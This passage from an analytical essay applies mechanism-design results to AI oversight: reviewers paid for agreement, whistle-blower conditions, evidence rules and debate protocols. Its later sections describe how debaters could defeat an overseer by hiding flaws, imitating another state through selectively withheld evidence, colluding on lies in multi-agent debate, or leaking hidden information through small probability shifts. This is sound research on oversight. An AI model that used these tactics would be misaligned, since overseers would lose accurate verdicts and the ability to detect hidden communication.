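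The strict form matters because many familiar rules make honesty only weakly best. In a Vickrey auction, for example, a winner who raises its bid changes nothing. Morris gives a way to make honesty strictly best when values are private. With a small probability, the seller abandons the auction, picks a bidder at random and sells to that bidder with probability equal to its bid b, at a price of b/2. If picked, a bidder who values the object at θ expects a gain of b(θ − b/2), which is greatest only at b = θ.

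The contraction property is also necessary, provided that each player's report affects the outcome in at least some cases. Suppose a mechanism robustly implements f, and take any pattern of lies. If a message is rationalizable for the type that a player is pretending to be, the procedure must at some point delete it for the player's true type, or the lie would work. The first such deletion stops some type θᵢ from posing as θᵢ′. All the other players' lies are still available at this stage, so θᵢ must have an alternative that it prefers to the lie in every state where the others could be telling those lies. But a genuine θᵢ′ facing honest opponents does not prefer this alternative, because otherwise it would not send its own message. Player i's preference therefore switches between the reported state and the true one. By single crossing, the aggregate must have moved in the same direction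 as i's type, as the contraction property requires. This proof uses lotteries over outcomes, and Bergemann and Morris did not know whether the result holds for every mechanism without lotteries.

When the aggregator is linear, hᵢ(θ) = θᵢ + Σγᵢⱼθⱼ, the contraction property holds exactly when the matrix of absolute values |γᵢⱼ|, with zeros on the diagonal, has its largest eigenvalue below 1. In the symmetric case with I players, this eigenvalue is |γ|(I − 1), so at γ = 0.2 the overseer can have up to five players, and robust implementation is impossible with six.

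With two players, the eigenvalue is the square root of |γ₁₂γ₂₁|. If γ₁₂ = 2 and γ₂₁ = 0.3, it is about 0.77. Player 1 cares more about player 2's information than about its own, but the rule still works because player 2 cares much less about player 1's information.

Outside settings with an aggregator, the corresponding condition is *robust monotonicity*. Bergemann and Morris (2011), in *Robust implementation in general mechanisms*, proved it necessary and, with mild extra assumptions, sufficient. Morris explains the condition using whistle-blowers. For any pattern of lies that would produce a wrong outcome, there must be a player whom the overseer could reward for exposing it. The player must prefer the reward, which is itself an outcome, to the result of the lies, whatever it believes about the types behind the others' reports. It must also not want the reward if the others are being honest,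 or it would have a reason to raise false alarms. In the public good example, the reward is the outcome from a report slightly closer to the truth.

### Players who want the same thing

When γ = 1, every player values the public good at the sum of all the types, so they all want the same amount of it. The efficient rule is ex post incentive compatible, as it always is when interests are identical. But with two or more players, γ(I − 1) is at least 1, so the contraction property fails and no mechanism can guarantee the right outcome, even though the players have no conflict of interest.

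In the earlier example, two players each know one binary fact. Both always lying is an equilibrium that is worth 1 to each player, while honesty is worth 3 to each and an outcome that matches only one fact is worth 0. Bergemann and Morris consider an obvious repair, which lets player 1 also report that player 2 is lying. The overseer then reverses player 2's report. If player 2 always lies, player 1's best reply is to report its own fact truthfully and flag the lie. If player 2 is always honest, player 1 reports truthfully without flagging a lie, and the outcome is right in both cases.

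But the players may disagree about which of the two conventions they are following. In the type space that Bergemann and Morris construct, each player has a type for every combination of a fact and a convention, and assigns probability 1 − ε to the other following the same convention. If ε is below 1/2, each player's best reply is to follow its own convention. The conventions clash with probability ε, and the overseer then gets player 2's fact wrong. This type space has a common prior, so this error can occur even if the players have the probabilities right.

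No other finite mechanism avoids the problem in this example. To rule out the equilibrium in which both players lie, a mechanism must give one of them a message that does better against the other's lie than the doubly wrong outcome, which is worth 1. Only the right outcome is worth more than 1, so that message must produce the right outcome when the other player lies. The lie is then a best reply for a player who expects that message, and it survives every round of deletion. It can therefore also be paired with the message an honest player would send and produce a wrong outcome.

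The problem disappears if the overseer has suitable extra outcomes. Bergemann and Morris give player 1 a safe option worth 2 to it in every state. If player 1 takes it, player 2 gets 2 for a true report of its own fact and 0 for a false one. The first round deletes player 1's lie, which could earn at most 1. Player 2 then expects player 1 either to be honest or to take the safe option. Honesty is better for player 2 in both cases, so the second round deletes player 2's lie. The third round deletes the safe option, because honesty now earns player 1 the full 3.

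Nobody ends up using the extra outcomes, but the overseer must be able to deliver them. Like an audit, they reward player 2 according to whether its report is true, so the players' interests no longer fully coincide. Ordinary payments would not be enough, because money is worth the same to a player whichever fact it knows.

### Interdependence between AI reviewers

None of these theorems is about AI reviewers. Applying them to reviewers requires deciding what γ stands for. The analysis below is by analogy and is not a published result.

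Players' preferences are interdependent if reviewer A would want a different verdict after learning what reviewer B knows. This is a property of their preferences over outcomes, before the overseer has chosen any rule. Paying reviewers for agreement makes one reviewer's best filing depend on the other's, but that isn't interdependence in this sense, because the overseer introduced the dependence and can remove it. A private stake in passing bad work isn't interdependence either, as long as it affects only the reviewer who has it.

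Suppose a program has I modules, a different reviewer knows the quality of each, and the overseer must decide how widely to deploy the program. If each reviewer cares only about how the whole program performs, γ is 1. This would be true of copies of one model that share that goal and have seen different modules. The copies might predict one another unusually well, which would make equilibrium a more reasonable assumption, but the shared goal does not itself provide a guarantee.

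The overseer could weaken the dependence by changing the rewards. Suppose each reviewer's reward per unit of deployment puts weight w on the quality of its own module and 1 − w on the total quality of all modules. A unit is then worth θᵢ + (1 − w)Σθⱼ to reviewer i, where the sum covers the other modules, so γ = 1 − w. With two reviewers, any positive w is enough in principle, but five reviewers need w above 3/4 and 11 need it above 0.9. Adding reviewers to a team with shared rewards therefore makes the guarantee harder to obtain, even if each new reviewer brings useful information.

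Reviewers who examine the same thing can also be interdependent, because each one's evidence bears on the other's estimate. Bergemann and Morris model this with two players. Each cares about the sum of a common component and a private one, and sees one noisy signal of that sum. If the common component, the private components and the noise all have variance 1, γ is 0.2. Reducing the variance of the private components to 0.1 raises γ to about 0.76. Reducing the variance of the noise to 0.1 as well lowers γ to about 0.31, because a player with a more accurate signal learns less from the other's.

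More accurate signals do not help if there is no private component. In that case γ₁₂ is the ratio of player 1's noise variance to player 2's, and γ₂₁ is the inverse. Their product is 1 however accurate the signals are, so the eigenvalue test fails. Bergemann and Morris acknowledge some tension in this model between the assumption that players agree on how signals arise and the robustness requirement, which lets them believe anything about one another's signals. They reconcile the two with an "admittedly stark" story, in which players may receive further information about the others' signals that need not fit any common prior.

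Hierarchies pass the eigenvalue test most easily. If B's preferences depend on A's information but A's preferences do not depend on B's information, the eigenvalue is zero however strong B's dependence is. Deletion settles A's report in the first round and B's in the second, and a longer chain takes one round per layer. The scheme that audits reviewer A and pays B for agreeing with A has the same structure.

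If a reviewer cares only about its reward, its evidence does not affect its preferences over verdicts and payments. A reviewer that has found a flaw therefore wants the same things as one that has found none. No rule can separate them without relying on their beliefs, unless the reward depends on the truth. Such a reward again requires something like an audit.

Training might also give AI systems some aversion to lying. In the public good example, suppose that misreporting costs a player κ/2 times the square of the misreport, on a scale where the best reply above maximises −½(rᵢ − θᵢ − γΣ(θⱼ − rⱼ))². The best reply becomes

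rᵢ = θᵢ + γΣ(θⱼ − rⱼ)/(1 + κ),

and deletion leads to the truth whenever γ(I − 1) is below 1 + κ. Three reviewers with γ = 0.5, for whom no mechanism works otherwise, would converge as fast with κ = 0.25 as reviewers with γ = 0.4 and no such aversion. This goes beyond Bergemann and Morris's model, where players care about outcomes and not about messages. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux study a preference for honesty among players who all know the state, and there two rounds of deletion are enough. With interdependent values a slight preference may not be sufficient, and the overseer would need a lower bound on κ that holds for every reviewer.

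## What if the players know the facts but cannot predict one another?

In the first version of the two-reviewer game, the players knew the state of the world and the overseer did not, so the players were unsure only of each other's behaviour. *Rationalizable Implementation* (Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux, 2010) studies which social choice functions an overseer can implement in this setting if every rationalizable strategy must lead to the right outcome. The answer is a slightly stronger version of a condition that Eric Maskin found for Nash equilibrium in the 1970s.

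### A whistle-blower who must have something to lose

Suppose the true state is θ′, but all the players behave as they would in θ, where a different outcome is right. As with robust monotonicity, the overseer needs a whistle-blower to break up the false consensus. A social choice function f is *Maskin monotonic* if, whenever f(θ) ≠ f(θ′), there are a player i and an outcome y (which may be a lottery) such that

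uᵢ(f(θ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(y, θ) and uᵢ(y, θ′) > uᵢ(f(θ), θ′).

*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls player i a whistle-blower and y a test allocation. The first inequality means that the whistle-blower gains nothing from a false alarm, and the second makes a true alarm worthwhile. *Strict Maskin monotonicity* replaces ≥ with >, so a false alarm must leave the whistle-blower worse off.

The difference between Maskin monotonicity and strict Maskin monotonicity matters a great deal when players cannot predict each other. Suppose a program is either sound or faulty, and the overseer wants to release it if it is sound and repair it if it is faulty. Reviewer A doesn't care what happens to a sound program, but gets 1 if the overseer repairs a faulty one and 0 if the overseer releases it. Reviewer B doesn't care what happens to a faulty program, but gets 1 if the overseer releases a sound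 one and 0 if the overseer repairs it. The overseer's rule is Maskin monotonic, because A gains by asking for a repair if both reviewers call a faulty program sound, and B gains by asking for a release if both call a sound program faulty. But the rule is not strictly Maskin monotonic, because A would lose nothing by asking the overseer to repair a sound program, and B would lose nothing by asking the overseer to release a faulty one.

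If an overseer could count on Nash equilibrium, a simple mechanism would work. Each reviewer writes down 0 or 1, and the overseer releases the program if the numbers match and repairs it if they differ. When the program is faulty, A wants the numbers to differ and B is indifferent. In every equilibrium where neither reviewer randomises, A correctly predicts B's number and writes the other one, so the overseer repairs the program. When the program is sound, B correctly predicts A's number and matches it, so the overseer releases the program. Both verdicts depend on a correct prediction. If the program is faulty and A expects B to write 0, A writes 1, and if B also writes 1, the overseer releases a faulty program.

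No other mechanism avoids this. When the program is sound, A is indifferent, so every message A could send is rationalizable. Any message B might send in that state must therefore lead to a release, whatever A sends. By the same reasoning, any message A might send when the program is faulty must lead to a repair, whatever B sends. If A sent one of its messages for a faulty program and B sent one of its messages for a sound program, the outcome would have to be both a release and a repair, which is impossible.

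The general proof follows the same idea, and *Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions* (Xiong, 2023) gives it in a more general form. Suppose a mechanism works, and consider a player in state θ who sends a rationalizable message. The message is a best reply to some belief about the others' rationalizable messages, and it leads to f(θ). Any other message that does equally well against that belief is also a best reply, so it is rationalizable too and must also lead to f(θ). Every message that leads elsewhere is therefore strictly worse in θ. If strict Maskin monotonicity fails for θ and θ′, none of these strictly worse outcomes becomes better than f(θ) when the state changes to θ′, so the player's original message is still a best reply. This holds for every player, so all the messages that are rationalizable in θ are also rationalizable in θ′, where they produce the wrong outcome.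 Under Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the overseer can attach a different outcome to a message that does only equally well, and trust the players not to send it.

### The mechanism

Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux also prove a converse. With at least three players, strict Maskin monotonicity is sufficient for rationalizable implementation if the social choice function meets two further conditions. It must be *responsive*, meaning that it never selects the same outcome in two different states. It must also satisfy *no worst alternative*, meaning that in every state, each player strictly prefers the selected outcome to at least one other.

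The proof uses a mechanism in which every player names a state and may also name an outcome and some positive whole numbers. Xiong describes three cases:

1. If all the players name the same state θ, the outcome is f(θ).
2. If all but one name θ, the dissenter may pick any outcome that it would not prefer to f(θ) if θ were true. It also names a number n. It gets its pick with probability 1 − 1/n, and an unattractive fallback with probability 1/n.
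3. In every other case, the player who names the highest number may pick any outcome at all, again with a risk of a fallback that shrinks as the player names a higher n.

Take several reviewers who all value the release of a program at 2 if it is sound and 0 if it is faulty, a repair at 1, and scrapping the program at −1. (An overseer could simply ask one of these reviewers, but the mechanism also covers groups in which no single player is reliable in every state.) Suppose the program is faulty and all the others call it sound. The last reviewer gets 0 by going along. By dissenting and picking a repair, with scrapping as the fallback, it gets

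(1 − 1/n) × 1 + (1/n) × (−1) = 1 − 2/n,

which is 0.8 for n = 10 and 0.98 for n = 100. Going along is therefore not a best reply. Nor is any particular dissent, since a higher number would always do better.

The mechanism removes all disagreement because a reviewer who thinks that the second or third case might occur can always improve on its message by raising a number, so no message is a best reply to that belief. The only messages left are those of reviewers who are certain that everyone will name the same state. Strict Maskin monotonicity rules out agreement on a false state. Agreement on the true state survives because a reviewer who dissents from it only adds a risk of the fallback.

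Responsiveness prevents confusion over which fault to name. Suppose a fault in the first module and a fault in the second both call for a repair. It might be stable for all reviewers to name the first fault even when the second is the real one, since the outcome is the same. This does no harm under Nash equilibrium. But reviewers who cannot predict one another might split, half naming each fault, and the mechanism would treat this as a dispute and might scrap the program.

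### What later work changed

Xiong found the exact conditions for three or more players without either of these assumptions. If the right outcome in some state is a player's worst possible outcome, that player has nothing to lose there, and all its messages are rationalizable. The overseer has to ignore that player's reports in that state. Since the overseer does not know the state, the reports must also determine whose reports to ignore. In Xiong's mechanism, the players who have something to lose in a given state establish that state by agreeing among themselves. The corresponding condition lets the players rule out false states one after another, and each step needs a whistle-blower who has something to lose in all the states still under consideration. Xiong also traces the close resemblance between Maskin's condition and its strict version to the "no worst alternative" assumption, without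 which the two theories look less alike.

The 2011 published version of the theorem does not carry over to two players, the usual number in a debate. Jain, Korpela and Lombardi (2022), in *An Iterative Approach to Rationalizable Implementation*, give an example with two players and three states, where outcome b is right in the first two states and outcome a is right in the third. One player may act as if the state were the first and the other as if it were the second. Under Nash equilibrium, the overseer can punish this mismatch with a bad outcome, but under rationalizability the preferences in the example force the overseer to choose b after a mismatch. The mismatched pair of messages is then also an equilibrium in the third state, where b is wrong. The paper gives a different condition that is necessary and sufficient for rationalizable implementation with two or more players.

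Giving up equilibrium can make an overseer's task easier when several outcomes are acceptable. In *Rationalizable Implementation of Correspondences*, Kunimoto and Serrano require the rationalizable outcomes in each state to be exactly the acceptable ones. Suppose a and b are acceptable in θ, but a is not acceptable in θ′. Maskin's condition then requires some player to change its ranking of a against another outcome when the state changes. Kunimoto and Serrano's *uniform monotonicity* is also satisfied if a player changes its ranking of b instead. In their mechanism, the players elect a "king" who dictates the outcome. Each player may expect a different king, who will choose that player's favourite acceptable outcome. Equilibrium would exclude these expectations because they cannot all be right.

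Kunimoto and Saran (2020), in *Robust Implementation in Rationalizable Strategies in General Mechanisms*, return to players who are uncertain about one another's payoff types. They compare the goal of getting the right outcome in every equilibrium with the goal of getting it from all rationalizable play, in both cases on every type space. Both goals exclude the same wrong outcomes, but the first requires an equilibrium to exist on every type space, while the second requires only that rationalizable strategies exist. The condition for the second goal, *weak robust monotonicity*, is therefore easier to satisfy than the strict robust monotonicity that Bergemann and Morris found for the first. The two conditions coincide for responsive social choice functions. Finite mechanisms always have an equilibrium, so for them the two goals coincide, and the distinction matters only to an overseer willing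 to use infinitely many messages.

### Naming the highest number

Many economists think nobody should be willing to do that. It is hard to say what a real player would do when it expects a dispute and has no best reply. Any AI system with a limit on its output also has a highest number it can write.

The proof fails if the numbers are capped. Suppose the cap is 1,000, and six reviewers with different favourite outcomes expect a split of three against three. No reviewer can end the dispute by switching sides, so each does best to name 1,000 and ask for its favourite. These messages are best replies to one another and survive deletion, and whoever wins the tie gets its favourite outcome. A finite substitute is the *modulo game*, in which the players' numbers jointly determine the winner by clock arithmetic. But this game has an unwanted equilibrium in which the players randomise, as *Direct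 Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2021) recounts from a 1992 critique by Matthew Jackson.

The usual defence of devices such as unbounded games is that they show what is possible, and nobody proposes to run them. This is fair for the negative results. The proof that strict Maskin monotonicity is necessary doesn't use an unbounded game, so an overseer whose rule violates the condition can stop looking for a mechanism. The positive results are less reassuring, since they might hold only for mechanisms that nobody could build.

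Money often makes a finite mechanism possible. In the example with reviewers A and B, the overseer could ignore B and pay A 0.1 whenever A reports that the program is sound. A then loses 0.1 by reporting a sound program as faulty, and gives up 0.1 to gain 1 by reporting a faulty program truthfully. Honesty is therefore strictly dominant, and the mechanism needs only two messages. Less is known about players with private information. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, lists implementation by finite, direct mechanisms under incomplete information among the main unsolved problems. When the players know the state, approximate implementation, which produces the right outcome with probability close to 1, is possible under much weaker conditions, but Kartik and Tercieux (2008), in *Implementation with Evidence*, note that the outcome in the remaining cases may be arbitrarily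 bad.

### Debaters who only want to win

All of these conditions rely on players whose preferences change with the state. Suppose two AI debaters argue about whether the program is sound. Debater A gets 1 if the verdict is "sound", debater B gets 1 if it is "faulty", and neither cares which is true. A whistle-blower must prefer f(θ) to y in one state and y to f(θ) in the other, but neither debater's ranking ever changes. So only a rule that gives the same verdict in both states satisfies Maskin's condition.

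A more basic argument gives the same result without using monotonicity. If the debaters can say the same things in both states and get the same rewards for them, they are playing the same game in both, so the same strategies are rationalizable whether the program is sound or faulty. Banerjee and colleagues observe that the argument holds for any solution concept the overseer adopts. More rounds, cross-examination or cleverer debaters do not help as long as every statement remains available in both states.

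Even partial implementation fails here. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so all Nash equilibria give each debater the same expected payoff. The probability of the verdict "sound" is therefore the same in both states, whichever equilibrium the debaters play. Letting the overseer also fine both debaters for disagreeing makes partial implementation possible, because honest agreement is then an equilibrium. But agreement on the false answer is also an equilibrium, as it was for the two reviewers paid to agree.

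The overseer can avoid this problem in two ways. It can use an audit to tie the debaters' rewards to the truth, or it can make the available messages depend on the state, as debate does. For example, a test input that crashes a program exists only if the program is faulty, and a correct proof that it never crashes exists only if the program is sound. This helps only if the judge can tell such an argument from a fake. If B can produce an equally convincing crash report for a sound program, the report is available in both states, like any other statement.

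### Implementation with evidence

Economists call a message *hard evidence* if a player can send it only in certain states, so that sending it proves that one of those states is the true one. Kartik and Tercieux worked out how evidence relaxes Maskin's condition when the players all know the state. Suppose f(θ) ≠ f(θ′) and no player's preferences over outcomes differ between the two states. The overseer can still stop the players in θ′ from passing it off as θ if one of two things is true:

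- the evidence that the players submit in θ is not all available in θ′, or
- some player has evidence in θ′ that it would not have in θ, and f(θ) is not already that player's favourite outcome.

Let θ be the state where the program is sound and θ′ the state where it is faulty. The first option is a proof of soundness, which A cannot supply for a faulty program. The second is an input, held by B, that crashes the program. The overseer needs only one of these. B wants the verdict "faulty", so it will present such an input if it has one, and the overseer can treat B's silence as a sign that the program is sound.

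The final clause, about the favourite outcome, matters when only A knows the crashing input. The evidence still differs between the two states, but A already gets its favourite verdict by keeping quiet, so no verdict could reward it for disclosing the input. In the faulty state A can do everything it would do in the sound state, and B has no evidence to contradict it. Elchanan Ben-Porath and Barton Lipman, who studied the same problem independently, found that when preferences are the same in every state, a rule can give different outcomes in two states only if some player's evidence differs between them. They call this condition *measurability*. Kartik and Tercieux's example of the player who is already satisfied shows that measurability is not enough unless the overseer can also reward disclosure.

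Xiong's result about players with nothing to lose also applies to debate. When debaters care only about winning, a correct verdict gives the debater on the wrong side its worst outcome, so every message available to that debater is rationalizable. A working rule must therefore let the right side win against anything the other side could say. The rule "declare the program faulty only if B shows a crash" meets this requirement if B always has a crashing input when the program is faulty. A rule based on the eloquence of both speeches does not, unless the debater on the right side can always outdo the other. Threatening fines for refuted claims would give the losing debater something to lose.

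Banerjee and colleagues use such fines to show that any measurable rule can be implemented with two or more players. Their method avoids unbounded games, and the only thing the designer must know about the players' preferences is a limit on how much the outcome matters to them. Each player reports a state and submits evidence. In their example, a government must decide whether to allow, shrink or scrap a building project, depending on whether the threat to the environment is low, medium or high. A building firm always wants the largest project, and an environmental organisation always wants none. The threat is medium, and the firm has a document proving that it is not low, while the organisation can prove nothing. If the threat were high, both could prove it.

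With two players, and outcomes that differ in value by less than 1 to each of them, the rules are:

- A player whose claim the other player's evidence refutes pays the other 5.
- A player pays 2 if its claim lacks support, meaning that somebody has not shown all the evidence they would have if the claim were true.
- A player pays 1 if the two claims imply different things about what evidence that player has.
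- Whenever any claim lacks support, each player pays a further fine of up to 1, which is smaller the more its evidence rules out.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that truth-telling is the only Nash equilibrium, even when players can randomise, and the only result of repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies. In this example, deleting strategies that are never a best response also leads to the truth, in three rounds. First, the firm always shows its document. If the organisation claims "low", the document earns the firm 5, and if the organisation claims anything else, hiding the document leaves that claim without support and raises the firm's own fine. Second, the organisation expects the document, so it would have to pay 5 if it claimed "low". Claiming "high" would cost it 2 for lack of support, and could gain it at most 1 from avoiding a disagreement and less than 1 from a better outcome,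 so it claims "medium". Third, the firm expects the organisation to claim "medium". If the firm claimed "low", it would imply that its own document does not exist, and disagreeing with the organisation would cost it 1, which is more than it could gain from a larger project. The firm therefore also claims "medium", and neither player pays anything.

The firm is in the same position as the debater who alone knows the crashing input. The fines make the firm reveal its evidence, which a verdict alone could not do. But each player has to know the state. The overseer also has to know what evidence each player would have in each state, which is a lot to know about an AI system.

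Limits on time or space can also make a rule impossible to implement. Kartik and Tercieux consider experts who have room to prove only one of two propositions. A single such expert can prove the first proposition whether or not the second is also true, so no implementable rule can reserve a separate outcome for the case where both are true. A second expert with room for the other proof would remove that obstacle. Kartik and Tercieux also show that a slight dislike of lying can replace hard evidence. Any rule can be implemented in Nash equilibrium if there are at least three players, at least two of them would prefer something else whatever the outcome, and in each state at least one player even slightly dislikes misreporting it.

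### When nobody knows who has the evidence

A debater may know that a program is faulty without knowing whether its opponent has found the crash. In *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, Banerjee and Chen (2022) study players who know the state but know only the probability that the others hold a given piece of evidence. In their example, a court must set damages, and the plaintiff always wants more while the defendant always wants less. The plaintiff may have a document proving that the damage is not low. It has this document with probability 0.6 if the damage is medium and 0.4 if it is high.

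A plaintiff with medium damage can hide the difference in odds by withholding the document a third of the time. The court then sees it with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, exactly as if the damage were high. Banerjee and Chen call this a *perfect deception* and show that no mechanism can separate the two states without relying on the players' preferences. They also prove that ruling out such deceptions is enough for implementation. If high damage came, however rarely, with a second document that existed only in that state, a plaintiff with medium damage could no longer copy the pattern.

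In that case, it's possible that no single report exposes the lie, so their mechanism lets players bet against the claimed odds. They compare it to a deck of cards with one black card missing. A bet that pays 0.99 on red and loses 1 on black has an expected value of −0.005 with a full deck but about +0.015 with the short one, so only someone who knows that a card is missing should want to take it.

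In debate, the example means that a debater can mislead without forging evidence. By choosing when to withhold true evidence, it can imitate a state in which that evidence is rarer. Banerjee and Chen's mechanism is finite and needs only a bound on how much the players care about the outcome. Their result protects an overseer who does not know what the players want, but because they prove it for Bayesian equilibrium, it assumes that the players can predict one another's strategies.

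## Do the guarantees of AI debate depend on what the debaters believe?

In its basic form, debate is a *zero-sum* game, where one debater's gain is the other's loss. Each player has a *minimax* strategy, which guarantees at least a certain payoff (the *value* of the game) whatever the opponent does. If the debater defending the correct answer has a strategy that always wins, it can ignore its opponent's beliefs, abilities and plans. But a rational player need not use its minimax strategy, and its choice can affect the verdict.

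### A winning strategy that a debater may not use

Suppose debater A defends a faulty program with a two-step argument. A has hidden a flaw in one of the steps, and debater B knows that there is a flaw but not where. B can check both steps, which always exposes the flaw, or check only step 1. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so B's payoffs are:

| | Flaw in step 1 | Flaw in step 2 |
|---|---|---|
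| B checks both steps | 1 | 1 |
| B checks only step 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every Nash equilibrium gives the right verdict. If B took the shortcut with any positive probability, A would put the flaw in step 2, and B would then do better to check both steps.

Rationalizability allows a wrong verdict. If B is certain that the flaw is in step 1, taking the shortcut is a best reply. If A expects the shortcut, its best reply is to put the flaw in step 2. If A expects B to check both steps, it loses either way, so putting the flaw in step 1 is also a best reply. The deletion procedure therefore deletes no strategies, and it remains possible that B takes the shortcut, A puts the flaw in step 2, and A wins.

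If the extra checking doesn't lower B's payoff, the shortcut is a best reply only when B is certain of step 1. But suppose that checking both steps lowers B's payoff by 0.15 compared with checking one. A full check earns 0.85, while a B that is 90% sure of step 1 expects 0.90 from the shortcut. B strictly prefers the shortcut whenever it is more than 85% sure of step 1. Overconfidence, which researchers have measured in AI debaters, makes B more likely to pass that threshold.

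A larger prize for winning can make B prefer the full check, but the prize needed grows with B's confidence about where the flaw is. With a prize of W, a B that is 90% sure prefers the full check if 0.1W exceeds 0.15, so W must be above 1.5. If B is 99% sure, W must be above 15, and if B is certain, no prize is large enough. A bonus of more than 0.15 for checking both steps works whatever B believes. The full check then earns more than 1 wherever the flaw is, while the shortcut earns at most 1, so full checking is strictly dominant. However, the overseer must be able to tell whether B really checked both steps.

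The deduction for checking also makes the game non-zero-sum, so even Nash equilibrium can permit errors. Suppose A sometimes defends a sound program honestly, and B does not know when. In one equilibrium, A hides a flaw in step 2 of 10% of its arguments and B checks only step 1. A full check would gain B 0.10 on average, less than the 0.15 deducted for it. A wins every time, so it has no reason to change either. The bonus removes this equilibrium too.

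### Would a stronger deletion procedure help?

One strategy *weakly dominates* another if it does at least as well against every strategy the opponent might use, and better against at least one. When checking is free, a full check weakly dominates the shortcut, and a flaw in step 2 weakly dominates a flaw in step 1. Deleting weakly dominated strategies therefore leaves the right verdict as the only possible outcome.

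With the cost of 0.15, the shortcut is no longer weakly dominated, because it does better than checking both steps when the flaw is in step 1. Putting the flaw in step 1 is still weakly dominated, however. Once the procedure deletes that strategy, B expects a flaw in step 2 and checks both steps, because that gives a payoff of 0.85 instead of 0.

This requires more of B than rationality. The usual reason for avoiding weakly dominated strategies is caution, since a player who thinks every opposing strategy is possible would never use a weakly dominated one. B has to believe that A is cautious in this way, but B itself must be incautious enough to rule out a flaw in step 1 altogether. The argument also assumes that A chooses where to put the flaw. An AI system that makes a mistake without noticing has not chosen where the mistake occurs, and B may have good evidence that most such mistakes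 occur in step 1.

Training could partly replace the reasoning that these models assume. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned over many rounds with the best single strategy in hindsight. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) treats debate as mainly a zero-sum game, which players can learn to play well by keeping their regret low. When checking is free, a full check would have won every round of the two-step game, so a B with an average regret of 0.01 wins at least 99% of the rounds. But this is an average over the opponents that B met in training. If those opponents rarely put flaws in step 2, B can always take the shortcut and still have low regret.

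### When there are more than two debaters

A debater in a larger group may have no strategy that wins whatever the others do. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, studied a group of AI agents that all know the right answer to a question with two possible answers. They commit to answers in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. If they disagree, each presents evidence for its own answer, and a human picks the answer with the most support, then randomly picks one of the agents who gave it. Every agent wants to be picked. In one version, the agents also slightly prefer the human to be wrong, and evidence for the truth is slightly more persuasive than evidence for the false answer.

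Sornwanee solved this game for *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which each agent correctly predicts how later agents would respond to anything it might do. In this equilibrium, the agents all tell the truth if there is an even number of them and all lie if there is an odd number.

With two agents, the truth wins a tie because its evidence is more persuasive. The second agent therefore does better by telling the truth whatever the first does, so the first will tell the truth too, as long as it expects the second to be rational. With three agents, suppose the first tells the truth and the second lies. The third then decides the majority and has a one-in-two chance of selection either way, so it lies because it slightly prefers an error. The second agent foresees this and lies, because sharing the win with one other agent is better than sharing it with two. The first expects both of them to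 lie, so it lies as well.

But if the first of the three agents expected the other two to be honest, it would be honest too, because they would outvote it if it lied. Its choice depends on its beliefs, as it did under the rule that paid two reviewers to agree. A mistake about the others' slight preference for error would be enough to change its answer. Sornwanee also found that the pattern reverses, with odd-numbered groups honest and even-numbered groups lying, if the truth is slightly harder to support and the agents slightly prefer the human to be right.

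### From unlimited debaters to efficient ones

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the two-player version and based it on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regarded this as an empirical question. They hoped that, if the claim is true, in every Nash equilibrium both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

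They also proved a result about debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose A states how many primes lie below about a million. A also states how many lie in each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong. B says which one, A splits that half again, and after 20 rounds A and B disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. B doesn't have to guess A's strategy, because it can see A's figures. But B has to know which figure is wrong, and for harder problems that may be beyond any real system.

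Beth Barnes described the resulting difficulty in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A claims that x is prime, and supports this by dividing the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claiming that none of the intervals contains a factor of x. Both debaters can quickly test that x is not prime, so they know that one of these claims is false, but neither can find out which without factoring x. B's strategy of checking everything was laborious before, but here it is impossible, so B can only guess where the flaw is.

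*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) solved this for a smaller class of problems. In its simplest protocol, debater A writes out its whole argument in steps that a human could check. Debater B points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and its work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument.

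Honesty always wins in this protocol, so it is weakly dominant. However, the protocol saves effort only for the judge. B still has to check every step to be sure of finding the flaw, so if checking takes effort and B already has a confident guess, B has the same reason to take a shortcut as in the two-step game.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also designed a version of debate for human judgements that vary. At each step, debater A states the probability of each possible result, and the debaters jointly draw a random number to select one. Debater B can stop the debate at any step and have the judge compare A's probability with a sample of human answers. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5 whatever its opponent does.

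This is a minimax guarantee, not a dominance guarantee. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and the full procedure would produce it two thirds of the time or a little more. If A expects B never to object, A can state a probability of 1 for "yes" at the last step and expect to win every time, compared with about two thirds of the time under honest play. Honesty protects A if B might object, but A's best strategy depends on whether it expects an objection.

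Honest debaters can also have more than one way to win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that the judge in this protocol has to tolerate small errors in A's probabilities. In the most favourable cases, the judge's test does not detect errors below about 1/600. A can therefore send information about something unrelated to the question by adjusting its probabilities slightly up or down. Each round reveals very little, but they show that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, with hardly any effect on A's chance of winning. They propose a check for discrepancies that persist across rounds, which reduces the leak but does not eliminate it. The guarantees of debate concern the verdict, so a debater that also cares what its argument reveals can satisfy them while pursuing that aim.

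### An estimator that has to know its opponent

Writing out every step is impractical for a very long argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to splitting claims into subclaims but relieved B of having to find the flaw. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the 2026 revision corrects an error in its main theorem. The protocol works as follows:

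1. A, the prover, splits its claim into q subclaims.
2. B, the estimator, states how likely each possible combination of answers to the subclaims is.
3. A picks a subclaim for which it thinks B's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim, and A splits it in turn.

A gains reward, and B loses reward, when A correctly predicts the direction in which B's estimate for a claim conflicts with B's estimates for its subclaims. At the last level, the judge's answer replaces B's estimates. A also receives a small initial reward, which grows the more B's first estimate agrees with A's answer.

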